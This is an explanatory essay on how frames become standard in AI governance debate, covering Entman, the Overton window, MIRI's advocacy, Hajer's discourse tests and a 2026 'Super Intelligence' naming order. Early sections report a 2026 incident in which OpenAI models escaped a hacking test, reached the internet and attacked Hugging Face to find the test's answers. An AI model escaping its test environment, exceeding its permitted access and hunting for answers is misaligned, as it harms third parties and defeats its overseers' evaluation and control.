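# Changing how AI governance is discussed: how a frame becomes standard in public debate

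## Frames, public debate and why AI advocates try to change it

AI governance covers the laws, standards and company rules for building and using artificial intelligence. Many groups in the field draft policies, advise officials or study the technology. Some first try to change how people talk about AI. They reason that lawmakers respond to a problem based on how people describe it in public debate, so a proposal that sounds extreme today may sound ordinary once the description changes. Communication researchers call such a description a frame.

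The political communication scholar Robert Entman gave a standard definition in *Framing* (1993). To frame something is to select some aspects of it and make them more salient, meaning more noticeable, meaningful or memorable to an audience. A frame can define a problem, identify its cause, pass a moral judgment and suggest a remedy. In the cold war frame of American foreign news, the problem might be a civil war abroad, the cause communist rebels, the judgment that they were atheist aggressors, and the remedy American support for the other side. One sentence can do several of these things, and a text may leave some of them out.

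What a frame leaves out also matters. Entman illustrates this with an experiment in which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. When they said that the first programme would save 200 people, 72% chose it over the second, which had a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving no one. When they said instead that 400 people would die under the first programme, 22% chose it. Entman cautions that a frame's presence in a text does not prove that it influenced anyone, because people notice and remember what fits the ideas they already hold.

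### One incident in three frames

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. The models broke out of the test environment, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the test's answers. The Next Web's *The AI that hacked Hugging Face keeps looking less like a mastermind* reported that the attack involved 17,600 actions over four and a half days. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16, before it knew whose models were responsible, and OpenAI said on July 21 that they were its own.

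Some people placed the break-in within the existential-risk frame, which presents advanced AI as a possible cause of human extinction or permanent loss of human control. Observers who spoke to Booth for *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (2026) called the break-in the first real-world case of the loss of control that researchers had long feared. In Fortune's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026), Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI testing company Apollo Research, drew the lesson that more powerful agents are coming and nobody knows how to make them fully safe.

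In AI Now Institute's *What Really Happened When OpenAI Bots Escaped a Cybersecurity Test*, Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, blamed OpenAI for neglecting basic engineering practice and said that talk of autonomous machines helped the company escape responsibility. Her argument is close to the present-harms frame, which presents AI as a source of harm already under way, such as bias, lost jobs or injury to children.

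The race frame presents AI as a contest between states, especially the United States and China, that one side must win. The important detail for this frame is that Hugging Face's investigators first tried American models, whose safety filters blocked much of the work, and then switched to a Chinese one.

| | Existential-risk frame | Present-harms frame | Race frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem | AI agents acted outside human control | A company's product broke into another business | American defenders had to rely on a Chinese model |
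| Cause | Developers cannot yet make such agents fully safe | OpenAI neglected basic precautions | Limits on American models left a gap |
| Moral judgment | Carrying on as before is reckless | OpenAI is to blame, whatever its models did | Dependence on a rival is dangerous |
| Remedy | Slow or stop development until control is possible | Hold the company to account | Get ahead and stay there |

The facts alone cannot settle which column to use. Security researchers told reporters that the attack was noisy, used old techniques and owed a lot to human error, which fits Khlaaf's account. They were also struck by the agent's autonomy and stamina, which fits Hobbhahn's. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* argued that both accounts hold, since OpenAI is responsible for its models and does not fully control them. An analysis in Lawfare pointed out that OpenAI chose to describe models too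 capable to contain when it could have described a badly configured test, and that its apology also served as an advertisement.

Graham Webster, who studies Chinese technology policy at Stanford, made the most direct challenge to the race frame. He told Hendrix (2026), in *How the OpenAI-Hugging Face Hack May Affect the Geopolitics of AI Governance*, that the idea of a single race makes no sense until someone says what the race is to do. The United States and China could already do each other serious damage online, he said, and the new danger comes from criminals and terrorists who threaten both.

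The choice of frame matters because it influences which remedies people propose. Two members of Congress soon introduced a bill requiring developers of the most powerful systems to retain the ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down, according to SAN's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*. The chipmaker Nvidia launched an alliance of more than 40 organisations to promote open technologies for cyber defence. Germany's digital minister concluded that Europe must become self-sufficient in AI.

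### Framing, agenda-setting and persuasion

Framing is easy to confuse with agenda-setting and persuasion. Agenda-setting concerns how much attention an issue gets, whatever people say about it, while persuasion concerns what people believe.

Polls collected in *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* (Segerie, 2026) show that people can believe AI is harmful while paying it little attention. The share of YouGov respondents who expected AI to affect society negatively rose from 34% in December 2024 to 47% in June 2025. Yet only around 1% named AI when Gallup asked for the country's most important problem, and Pew's February 2025 list of 24 national problems did not include it. The Gallup figure is better evidence because Pew chose the items on its list. Segerie, who runs the French AI safety think tank CeSIA, adds that attention to AI has been rising quickly.

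Framing can also change people's answers without changing what they believe or value, by bringing one value to mind ahead of another. Entman cites survey research on AIDS from around 1990, in which a majority supported the rights of people with AIDS when the question stressed civil liberties, and a majority supported mandatory testing when it stressed public health.

A frame differs from a label, the word or phrase often used with it. CeSIA searched 1,534 written submissions to a United Nations consultation on AI governance. "Cyber" appeared in 518 of them, "superintelligence" in 15 and "takeover" in one. A reader of Segerie's essay then had an AI model read every submission for meaning, and it found 108 (7%) that raised loss of control or something similar in other words. Segerie replied that under 1% wrote of extinction or human disempowerment, a narrower point. Even so, the word search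 missed most of the submissions that raised concerns about loss of control.

### The Overton window

Advocates who want to change a debate often say that they want to move the Overton window, the range of policies that politicians can support at a given time without serious political damage. The idea comes from Joseph Overton, a senior vice president of the Mackinac Center for Public Policy, a free-market think tank in Midland, Michigan. According to the Mackinac Center's *What Is the Overton Window* (2025), Overton needed to explain to potential donors in the mid-1990s how a think tank could influence policy without contesting elections or voting on bills. He arranged the options on an issue from least to most government interference and marked the range that politicians could safely endorse. His colleagues named it the Overton window after he died in 2003.

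The Overton window describes a range of options at one moment but does not explain what moves that range. The Mackinac Center suggests many possible causes: the slow evolution of norms, social movements, families, churches, the media, mistaken beliefs and, rarely, a brave politician. Its examples don't explain the movement either. It infers that Prohibition was once inside the window from the fact that Prohibition became law, so the window cannot also explain why it became law. Candace Lightner founded Mothers Against Drunk Driving in 1980, and over the following decades American states adopted tough penalties. Saying that the window shifted is a fair summary of that history, but it doesn't show how much of the shift Lightner caused.

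Accounts also differ on how far politicians lead or follow public opinion. The Mackinac Center says they mostly follow, so an unpopular idea has to gain support in society first. Entman gives elites a larger role. Before the 1991 Gulf War, he writes, American leaders argued over whether to fight at once or try sanctions first. They did not debate negotiation between Iraq and Kuwait, so journalists did not treat it as news, few members of the public came to support it, and leaders felt no pressure to consider it. The Mackinac account would lead an advocate to spend money on the public, while Entman's would favor going first to officials and the people who brief them.

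### From frame to law

Lehman (2009), then president of the Mackinac Center, called Overton's idea a "theory of change", an organisation's account of how its work should lead, step by step, to its final aim. For groups that want to change the AI debate, the steps are roughly as follows.

1. A group produces a frame. It has to connect a problem to a remedy in words that outsiders can reuse. The AI researcher Richard Ngo has warned that alarm without a concrete proposal can feed the very race it was meant to stop, for instance by inspiring people to found new AI companies.
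2. Others repeat it. Journalists, researchers and officials need reasons of their own to do so, and they have to pass on the frame along with the label. A reporter can write "loss of control" and mean an ordinary security lapse.
3. It becomes the normal way to talk. For this, people who use other terms must pay some price. Entman notes that once a term such as "affirmative action" is widely accepted, a speaker who avoids it may lose credibility or simply confuse the audience. The political scientist Maarten Hajer built one of two tests of dominance on this idea.
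4. Some policies become easier to propose. Politicians have to notice the change and feel safer because of it, and the policies that benefit have to be the ones the group wanted. After the Hugging Face attack, advocates of shutdown powers, open models and European self-sufficiency all gained an argument.
5. Laws change. A proposal still has to survive lobbying, votes and enforcement. Segerie's example is the screening of orders for synthetic DNA, a safeguard against engineered pathogens. Experts have long recommended it and the American government's AI Action Plan mentioned it, yet it is still not mandatory.

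A chain like this is fragile. If each of the four transitions between steps had a 50% chance of happening, the whole chain would succeed about one time in sixteen. That estimate is too low in one respect, because events can move a debate partway along the chain without any group's help.

### MIRI's turn to communications

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit, reorganised itself around a version of this chain. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Brian and Sabine Atkins founded it in 2000 to speed up the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. Around 2003 it turned to alignment, the problem of making such systems do what people intend, and it later concentrated on technical research. By the end of 2020 its leaders thought their latest research programme had largely failed.

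MIRI's 2024 mission and strategy update explains that policy and communications took priority from 2023 because MIRI's leaders no longer expected alignment research to succeed in time and had found the public more receptive than they expected. Yudkowsky's essay in TIME, which called for a worldwide stop to large AI training runs, was the magazine's most-viewed web page for a week and led to questions at a White House briefing, according to MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter*. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement that put extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Chuck Schumer, then Senate majority leader, opened a forum by asking guests for their "p(doom)", their estimated probability of an AI catastrophe.

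MIRI credits a good part of this to other causes, including the release of ChatGPT and public warnings by the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. The debate was already shifting when MIRI decided to try to influence it, so MIRI's later effect is hard to isolate. Schumer's question is also weak evidence of belief, since a senator can ask for a p(doom) without thinking doom is likely. MIRI conceded in the update that policy efforts seemed "very unlikely to save us", but thought every other plan looked worse. One staff member dissented in a footnote, preferring to make technical arguments to scientific advisers, regulators and AI companies rather than philosophical arguments to the public.

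MIRI's communications strategy followed in May 2024. Gretta Duleba, then its communications manager, said the goal was to convince the major powers to shut down the development of frontier AI systems, the most capable ones, worldwide. The main audience was policymakers and their staff. The secondary audiences were the advisers they trust, especially in national security, and the general public, whose demands elected politicians want to satisfy. MIRI would also keep talking to technical experts, partly because they could catch its mistakes.

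MIRI planned to be blunt. Duleba rejected advice to stay well inside the Overton window and save up credibility, arguing that other groups already did that, that audiences could tell when someone was managing them, and that a diluted message would never motivate such a large measure. Duleba distinguished "rock" content, such as books and websites that stay useful for years, from "wave" content, such as interviews and social media posts that follow the news. A newcomer might discover MIRI through a talk show, read its book, and then subscribe to a newsletter that regularly reminds them of the subject. Above all, Duleba asked supporters to "normalize" the subject by raising it with friends and family. MIRI would leave protests and demonstrations of frightening AI abilities to others.

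Duleba also wrote that MIRI wanted to "shatter" the Overton window, not shift it. This departs from the usual chain, in which a politician might back a law because the idea has become safe to support. Duleba expected that route to produce weak compromises, and held that lawmakers would act strongly enough only if they understood that the technology would kill everyone, including their own children. MIRI therefore has the harder task of persuading lawmakers as well as changing the frame.

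Since then MIRI has published a book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and a sample treaty for a global halt. Its staff have appeared on Fox News and at a CNBC summit for chief executives. MIRI's *Announcing: AI StopWatch* (2026) introduced a daily news service that also covers jobs, privacy and low-quality AI content. MIRI hopes readers who come for those subjects will become more open to the argument about extinction. The same update reports mixed progress. *The AI Doc*, a documentary that MIRI promoted but did not make, sold around 80,000 tickets in ten days, which MIRI judged short of a critical mass. Senator Bernie Sanders held a forum in April 2026 on AI as an existential threat, and said there that the Senate had not seriously discussed it.

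By autumn, MIRI was writing that the global conversation on AI had begun. It pointed to a resignation from Anthropic, calls for a slowdown from AI executives and more than a thousand employees, and a series of incidents with rogue AI. These are signs that the subject was getting more attention and that more people were using MIRI's terms, but they don't measure MIRI's own contribution.

### Judging the work by minds moved

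Segerie's essay, from July 2026, turns this approach into advice for the whole field. Segerie argues that companies and governments do not apply many useful safety measures they already know about because the people who make and enforce policy mostly do not believe in the danger. Segerie therefore wants the field to focus on the 100 to 1,000 most influential policymakers and those around them. Each would move from knowing that serious people are worried to being convinced, then to being engaged, and finally to championing safety at some personal sacrifice. Segerie would judge work in AI governance by "minds moved, not by clever papers".

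By mid-2026, forty members of Congress, about 7%, had publicly discussed human-level AI or loss of control, a number that had doubled roughly every five and a half months. Segerie counted about three of them as champions. American AI governance employed around 3.6 researchers for every advocate, and Segerie would prefer one advocate per researcher, or even three. The argument for having so many advocates is that persuasion takes repetition. Even ten-minute doorstep conversations, among the most effective persuasion methods tested, shift attitudes by only about 0.08 standard deviations, so a single meeting with a busy official should achieve almost nothing.

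The proposed measure, a count of members of Congress, is harder to use than it sounds because it covers only what they say in public. Some may repeat the language without believing it, and others may keep their worries private. Segerie admits that the effect of advocacy is mostly impossible to trace, and that he has a stake in the answer because he runs a think tank that does this work.

Some critics would wait for a disaster to persuade people. Segerie replies that people recognise a warning only if they already know what it would mean. When Anthropic revealed the hacking abilities of its Mythos model in 2026, the officials Segerie met became more interested in cybersecurity, but their interest went no further. The Hugging Face attack, which became public soon after the essay appeared, partly supports both sides. People interpreted it through the frames they already had, as Segerie would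 expect, but it also moved some of them quickly. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called it the first such breach he had felt "viscerally". The policy analyst Dean Ball raises a different objection, that hasty action could lock in bad rules. Segerie attributes that dispute mainly to Ball's much lower estimate of the chance of catastrophe.

Another objection is that much policy work needs no public audience. The researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, whom Segerie quotes, attributes many recent policy successes to years of "semi-invisible" work that is hard to credit to anyone in particular. CeSIA does some of this work, helping the European Union's AI Office develop tests for harmful manipulation. Segerie accepts that an official can adopt a good recommendation without sharing the worry behind it, but thinks such wins are fragile because nobody will know how to defend the measure once it becomes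 inconvenient.

The objection applies more to some policies than to others. A regulator can adopt a testing standard with few people noticing. The worldwide halt that MIRI wants would attract public attention, because governments would have to defend it to companies, voters and one another.

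## What it means for a frame to be standard

Advocates who want a frame to become the normal way to talk need a way to tell when it has. A phrase can appear often in newspapers without changing what any ministry does, so counting headlines is not enough. Officials can also rewrite their procedures around an idea that most of the public has never heard of. In the 1990s, the Dutch political scientist Maarten Hajer used environmental disputes to distinguish these two cases.

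### Hajer's two tests

In *The Politics of Environmental Discourse*, Hajer asked when a discourse dominates a field of policy. A discourse is the shared stock of terms, assumptions and arguments that people use to discuss a subject. It is wider than a frame, and several frames can draw on it.

A discourse is dominant if it passes two tests. It passes the first, discourse structuration, when people in the field lose credibility if they ignore its ideas and categories. It passes the second, discourse institutionalisation, when governments and other organisations have built it into their laws, bodies and routines. Popularity is not enough for either test, since a term can be common and still optional.

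Hajer's definition of discourse shows why a test of practice is needed. In his 1995 book, quoted in Smith and Kern's *The transitions discourse in the ecological modernisation of the Netherlands* (2007), he held that people produce and change ideas, concepts and categories within "a particular set of practices". For pollution, those practices include deciding what to measure, whose evidence counts and who attends meetings. If these practices stay the same, they can change what a new idea means. For example, officials may adopt the vocabulary of prevention but still treat each spill as an isolated accident.

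Hajer also explained that people with different aims come to share a discourse by gathering around a storyline, a short account that lets them discuss a complicated issue without explaining all of it. Smith and Kern point out that members of such a coalition need not mean the same thing by the storyline, and that a loose meaning helps to recruit them. A loose meaning also makes the storyline easier for opponents to take over.

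### Acid rain in Britain and the Netherlands

Hajer developed the tests using the case of acid rain. Acid rain forms when sulphur dioxide and nitrogen oxides, many of them from coal-fired power stations, react with moisture in the air, and it often falls in a different country from the one that emitted the gases. In *Acid Rain*, Hajer (2020) calls it an "emblem" of environmental politics in the 1980s, because people understood environmental problems in general through this one. Governments arguing about acid rain were therefore also arguing about how to make environmental policy.

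The new discourse in the dispute was ecological modernisation. Its supporters held that governments could solve environmental problems within normal politics and that preventing pollution benefits both the economy and the environment. The older British habit was to deal with pollution case by case.

Britain became known as "the dirty man of Europe" for denying that its power stations damaged the environment abroad. Hajer (1995), in *Acid rain in Great Britain*, begins with the usual explanation that powerful people had an interest in delay and used scientific uncertainty as an excuse, but gives more weight to the routines of British policy-making. The language of ecological modernisation spread until the government had to answer in its terms. In *Catastrophe as a matter of choice* (1996), a review of Hajer's book in Times Higher Education, the historian Anna Bramwell noted that Britain and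 the Netherlands both issued national environmental plans around 1990 with photographs of the Earth on their covers.

In Britain, ecological modernisation met the test of structuration but not of institutionalisation, because decisions still followed the old routine. State bodies kept control of policy and were slow with pollution statistics. Nobody monitored the whole country consistently, nobody in the process spoke for the health of trees, and officials took small, pragmatic steps.

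In the late 1980s Dutch officials replaced their case-by-case approach with one based on critical loads, the amounts of pollution that an ecosystem can absorb without harm. They started with the goal of healthy trees and worked back to the targets needed to reach it. The government published its first National Environmental Policy Plan in 1989 and its second in 1993. By 1992, according to *Finding Your Place*, a history of how the Netherlands managed global environmental risks, the rules required a new plan every four years. Even a minister with no interest in ecological modernisation would therefore have had to produce one. Each plan had to include a strategy for eight to ten years and an operational plan for at most four.

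Even so, a discourse can pass both tests without making the trees any healthier. In the Dutch case, the word "institutionalised" covered limited reforms. Hajer called ecological modernisation a paradox because governments said the economy needed thorough structural change and then promoted selected repairs. Bramwell complained that Hajer never really established whether the Dutch approach had begun to work.

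In 2001 the fourth Dutch plan adopted the language of "transitions", meaning the replacement of whole systems for energy, transport and food over a generation. The new systems were supposed to meet the country's needs with one-twentieth of the resources. Researchers and officials had developed the idea together, and the government funded a large research programme on it. Smith and Kern drew on 27 interviews with participants and observers, and found that the new approach had only limited success in changing procedures in energy policy, the sector that took it up first and most eagerly. Officials found it hard to move away from their established strategy of funding research into new technology. So a government can adopt a frame in an official plan while the department that is supposed to carry it out changes little.

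The tests do not explain why people adopt a discourse without putting it into practice. Hajer's emphasis on routine and the older emphasis on interests both fit the British facts, since routines that delay action suit whoever would have to pay for it. If routine is the obstacle, advocates should work on monitoring, procedures and staffing. If the obstacle is cost, they need to compensate or defeat the people who would pay, which better language will not do.

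### A scale with five grades

Leipold, Feindt and colleagues write in *Discourse analysis of environmental policy revisited* that political science handbooks long ignored discourse analysis, largely because the editors thought it lacked clarity and did not test hypotheses. Hajer's tests are open to this criticism because they do not specify how many people must feel pressure to use a discourse, or how much credibility a person must lose by avoiding it. A scale with an observable sign for each grade makes it easier to check whether a frame is standard.

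| Grade | What has happened | Observable sign |
|---|---|---|
| Known | People recognise the frame, whether or not they accept it | Someone who rejects the frame can describe it correctly |
| Attributed | People repeat it as somebody else's view | Quotation marks, "so-called", "some researchers warn that" |
| Unattributed | People use it in their own voice | Reporters and officials state its problem and cause without naming a source or explaining the terms |
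| Shared ground | Opponents of its remedy argue inside it | They accept the problem and dispute its size, its cause or the cure |
| Built in | Organisations run on it | Statutes, forms, budgets, committee names and job titles use its categories |

Structuration corresponds roughly to shared ground, and institutionalisation to the built-in grade. Opponents provide better evidence than supporters that a frame is standard, because they have the most reason to avoid it. Suppose a company is fighting a bill that would require it to be able to shut down its models. If it argues that the bill would make models more likely to escape human control, it is arguing inside the existential-risk frame, even if it wins. It would be arguing outside the frame if it dismissed such an escape as science fiction. Heidy Khlaaf also argued outside the frame when she blamed the Hugging Face attack on poor engineering.

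People can also weaken a frame by arguing inside it. Smith and Kern list several tactics that people use against a rising discourse: ridiculing parts of it, portraying its supporters as self-serving, and slipping elements of another storyline into it. The last tactic looks like agreement at first, so an observer has to check whether the opponent still accepts the original problem after a few rounds of argument.

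The grades do not have to come in order. A regulator can build a technical category into its forms before any newspaper mentions it. Frames can also slip back to a lower grade, so a claim that a frame is standard needs a date. By Bramwell's account, global warming replaced acid rain as the problem seen as the worst for the environment after about 1986. The first Dutch plan came out three years later, so the Dutch were still building their approach into policy when acid rain, its emblem, was already losing prominence.

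### Labels, frames and belief

Each grade can apply to a label, the frame behind it, or belief in the frame's claims, and these three often spread separately.

A label spreads most easily because people need only repeat a word. For example, "frontier AI" has passed from expert papers into law, and an official can apply a rule about frontier models without having a view on why they are dangerous. A label is also easy to find, since a word search is enough.

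A frame can appear without its usual label, as concern about loss of control did in the United Nations submissions, so readers have to look for its parts to find it.

Belief is the hardest to observe, because people may adopt a frame only because it is useful. Smith and Kern note that some join a discourse coalition for tactical reasons, although committing to a discourse sometimes leads them to reconsider their interests. A company that says it fears losing control of its models may believe it, or may want to advertise how powerful the models are. What people say in confidence and what they give up are better evidence. A laboratory that delays a profitable product because it fears losing control gives stronger evidence of belief than one that signs a statement about the risk.

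Many people can also hold a belief when few use the frame, as the American polls on harm from AI showed. An advocate who mistook that belief for an established frame would expect voters to demand laws that few of them were thinking about. Advocates can also make the opposite mistake of assuming that officials who repeat a term accept the argument behind it, when those officials may still vote against the remedy it proposes.

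### Why a frame can be standard in one arena and absent from another

An arena is a setting with its own rules for what people say and repeat, such as the press, a legislature or a research field. Scientists lose credibility by overstating results, reporters by missing major stories, and members of Congress by ignoring their constituents. The same frame can help a speaker in one arena and embarrass them in another. "Loss of control" may be a precise technical term at a safety conference but may sound like a film plot to legislators at a budget hearing.

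Arenas also have their own subjects and tend to fit new problems into them. *Does discourse matter?* (Feindt and Oels, 2005) gives examples from environmental policy. Officials may treat climate change as a security question, or a resource shortage as a geopolitical one. They are then discussing the same physical problem without the environmental frame. The same can happen with AI. Defence officials are likely to see a model that can hack as a matter of rivalry between states, which fits the race frame, while a court may see a question of liability.

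National policy-making habits add to the differences. Bramwell described Dutch policy-making as more consensual and British policy-making as more oppositional and hence indecisive, which may help to explain why one discourse got further in The Hague than in London. How standard a frame is therefore depends on the arena. The existential-risk frame could be mainstream among AI researchers but not among tax officials.

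### The "Super Intelligence" order

An American executive order of 29 September 2026 is an unusually clear test of what makes a frame standard, because Donald Trump used it to try to make "super intelligence" the standard term for AI by ordering US agencies to use it. He had proposed the term at the United Nations a week earlier, arguing that "artificial" made the technology sound fake. He then asked his followers on Truth Social, his social media site, to choose between "super intelligence" and "superior intelligence". *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that about 65% of more than 50,000 votes went to "super".

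The order requires federal departments and agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in letters, press statements, websites, reports and policy documents. Existing rules, contracts and grants are exempt, and the requirement applies only as far as the law allows. *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026) reports that technology executives signed a separate accord with the administration the same day.

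The order kept the existing legal definition, so "Super Intelligence" means what a federal statute already defines as artificial intelligence, a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of objectives set by people. A spam filter seems to qualify. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, had 60 days, until 28 November, to draft a new definition for Congress and to consider whether it should replace the one in the statute. The White House appears to have published no draft by 6 December, when Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, still gave the statutory wording as the definition.

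Giella found that officials had mostly complied but that several important agencies were mixing the terms. The State Department called Pax Silica, a programme to strengthen the AI supply chain, a flagship effort on "Super Intelligence", but then used "AI" four times on the same page. The Department of Energy announced awards to advance Super Intelligence for science, but half of the 12 projects listed by its Office of Science had "AI" in their names.

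Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports Trump's "Super Intelligence" Rebrand Meets Uneven Adoption* (2026) summarises earlier reporting that found the same mixture. Immigration and Customs Enforcement asked companies for "SI-powered" surveillance of detention centres. The National Institutes of Health put up banners warning visitors that they might see both terms. But the Pentagon announced a project in the old terms one day after the order, and the Federal Trade Commission wrote "superintelligence" as one word. Recent press releases from the Department of Health and Human Services did not reflect the change. Government employees were spending time on guides to the new vocabulary.

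Some of this is probably ordinary delay, since large organisations have old web pages and a project whose acronym contains "AI" is awkward to rename. But the pattern also suggests that staff replaced "AI" in headings and opening sentences, where somebody would check, and still used it when describing their work.

### The older meaning of the word

"Superintelligence" already had a meaning and carried a different frame. It typically refers to a hypothetical intellect that exceeds human abilities, and groups such as MIRI use it for what they want governments to stop. On 23 September, six days before the order, Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reported that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to prohibit it. In early December Sanders called AI a national emergency and again demanded a ban. That week's news also included a warning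 from Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, that people could hardly keep control of a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than they are.

| | Older use of "superintelligence" | "Super Intelligence" in the order |
|---|---|---|
| What it covers | A future system far beyond human ability | Everything the statute counts as AI |
| Problem | People may lose control of it | The old name undersells the technology |
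| Cause | Developers are building it before they can control it | The name dates from a time of weaker systems |
| Moral judgment | Building it now is reckless | American innovators deserve credit |
| Remedy | Pause or ban it | Rename it and promote it |

Trump's use of "superintelligence" has a trace of the older frame. In December he said, "Sometimes it might be too super," and added that people had to be a little careful. But the order mostly associates the word with promise and national achievement. A group that had spent years trying to get officials to say "superintelligence" could not judge its success by the fact that they now say it.

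The overlap also creates a practical problem for anyone proposing a ban. Under the order's definition, a bill against "super intelligence" would appear to cover chatbots, medical software and spam filters. Its sponsors can avoid this by defining the term in the bill, but they will have to keep explaining the difference in public. Representative Ted Lieu of California has tried to keep the older meaning. He predicted that Congress would not use "SI" for AI in general, and reserved the term for a model that has reached or come close to the "high bar" of superintelligence.

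### Which grade the new term has reached

The label has reached different grades in different places.

| Arena | Use of "Super Intelligence" for AI in general | Grade of the label |
|---|---|---|
| Federal agencies | Required by presidential order; many documents mix it with "AI" | Built in, but thinly |
| Congress | Lieu expects members to refuse it, and the statute still uses the old term | Known |
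| California's government | Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to keep "artificial intelligence" | Known |
| Large technology companies | On third-quarter earnings calls only Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk used it consistently | Unattributed for two executives, mostly known for the rest |
| The press | Outlets report it as Trump's term; The Wall Street Journal and Newsmax have not adopted it | Attributed |

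Even Zuckerberg and Musk are weak evidence. Zuckerberg had already named a Meta division Superintelligence Labs in 2025, so the order may have had little effect on his vocabulary, and Musk still mixes the terms. The executives of Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet kept saying "AI" to their investors.

Inside the federal government, the label shows several signs of the built-in grade. It appears in procurement requests and in the name of an official body, the Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). But the body has no statutory authority, according to Stan (2026), in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*. A later president could also revoke the naming order with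 a signature. The Dutch planning rules were stronger because they required officials to set targets and revise them on a schedule. The naming order changes what officials write about AI but does not require them to assess or regulate it differently.

Whether the label has passed Hajer's test of structuration depends on what kind of penalty counts. People who refuse to use it do face a penalty. Trump has called them "the enemy", and on 27 October he criticised The Wall Street Journal for not using "the name which virtually everyone else is using, or soon will be". MIT Technology Review warned that the term could become a test of political loyalty, and noted that the administration had barred the Associated Press from some White House events after the agency declined to adopt "Gulf of America". Siegler (2026), in *SIgh*, argued that the term already was such a test, and that technology executives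 had little choice but to use it because their companies would suffer if they refused.

This pressure differs from the one Hajer described. In structuration, people who avoid the accepted terms look ignorant or irrelevant to others in the field. An engineer who says "AI" in a federal meeting risks annoying a superior, but everyone present understands and nobody thinks the engineer knows less. In a university or a newsroom, a speaker who says "SI" may lose credibility. On this reading, the label has not passed the test anywhere, although officials who depend on the president's favour have good reason to use it.

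The frame behind the label has made even less progress than the label itself. Lieu and Newsom reject its premise that the technology needs a new name. Whether someone complies or refuses also shows little about what they believe. An official who writes "SI" may agree with Trump that it is "a much more accurate term" or may be complying to keep their job.

Ten weeks is a short trial, and habit could still make "SI" standard even though the order has not. A new recruit who learns the job from documents about SI may come to find the older term odd. Trump has also promised to go further, although EconoTimes' *Trump Pledges to Ban 'AI' Term, While Existing Order Covers Federal Agencies* (2026) noted that he left open whether a new rule would reach beyond the government. Critics of the administration using "SI" voluntarily would be a better sign that the term had become standard than another order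 would.

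## How a minority's term becomes everyone's term

People often use a term they did not choose, and may not like, because others will understand it. An official and a regulator can write to each other more easily if both say "frontier models", but either would accept another phrase if the other used it too. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025) calls this kind of pattern a convention, meaning the outcome everyone expects when people could do two or more equivalent things.

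Conventions are hard to change because nobody gains by switching alone, but they can also collapse quickly. Suppose a committed minority keeps using a different term whatever the people around them do. Everyone who deals with them will sometimes use a different term from theirs. If the minority is large enough, those people do better by switching, which puts pressure on the rest. Researchers have tried to work out how large the minority must be, first with mathematical models, then with paid volunteers, and more recently with AI agents.

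### The naming game

The usual starting point is a model called the naming game. In the simple version by Baronchelli, Felici and colleagues, in *Sharp transition towards shared vocabularies in multi-agent systems*, a population has to settle on a name for one object. Each player keeps a list of names, which starts empty. A round goes like this:

1. The computer picks two players at random, one as speaker and one as hearer.
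2. The speaker says a name from their list, or invents one if the list is empty.
3. If the hearer already has that name, the round is a success, and both players delete every other name from their lists.
4. If the hearer does not have it, the round is a failure, and the hearer adds it.

Suppose the speaker's list contains "loss of control" and "rogue AI", and the hearer's contains only "runaway AI". The speaker says "loss of control", the round fails, and the hearer adds the term to their list. If the next speaker the hearer meets also says "loss of control", both of them drop every other term from their lists.

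Early on, players invent about one name for every two people, and most rounds fail. As the players' lists of names grow, they start to overlap. Successful rounds then eliminate the rarer names until only one is left, although no player is trying to bring about general agreement. The last stage is sudden, and more so in larger populations.

### A threshold near 10%

Advocates of a new term usually face an established one, so starting with empty lists is unrealistic for them. *Social consensus through the influence of committed minorities* (Xie, Sreenivasan and colleagues, 2011) starts with everyone using the old name except a committed minority who always say the new one. The other players can have the old name, the new name or both on their lists.

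A player who knows only the old name and hears the new one remembers both, then keeps only whichever name they hear next. When committed players are rare, most others who pick up the new name soon lose it. Once committed players reach about 9.8% of the population, enough players carry the new name to pass it on to each other, and the old one dies out. Just below that threshold, about 65% of the population still has only the old name.

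Below the threshold, the time the minority needs to win grows exponentially with the size of the population, so in a large population it never wins in practice. Above it, the time grows with the logarithm of the size, so a million people take only about twice as long as a thousand.

The 10% figure depends on details of the rules. It falls to about 7% if only the hearer updates their list after a success, according to *Committed activists and the reshaping of status-quo social consensus* (2015). If some people are more committed than others, it can range from 10% to 40%, according to *The Emergence of Consensus* (2017). The rules also make people very easy to sway, because someone who has heard the old name a thousand times and the new one once is equally likely to say either.

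### The experiment with people

*Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (Centola, Becker and colleagues, 2018) tested the idea on 194 people recruited online, in ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, software paired people at random and showed both partners the same face, and both typed a name for it at the same time. If the names matched, each earned 10 cents, and if not, each lost 10 cents, though nobody's total could go below zero. They then saw what their partner had typed. Nobody was paid for group-wide agreement on a name, but every group soon reached it.

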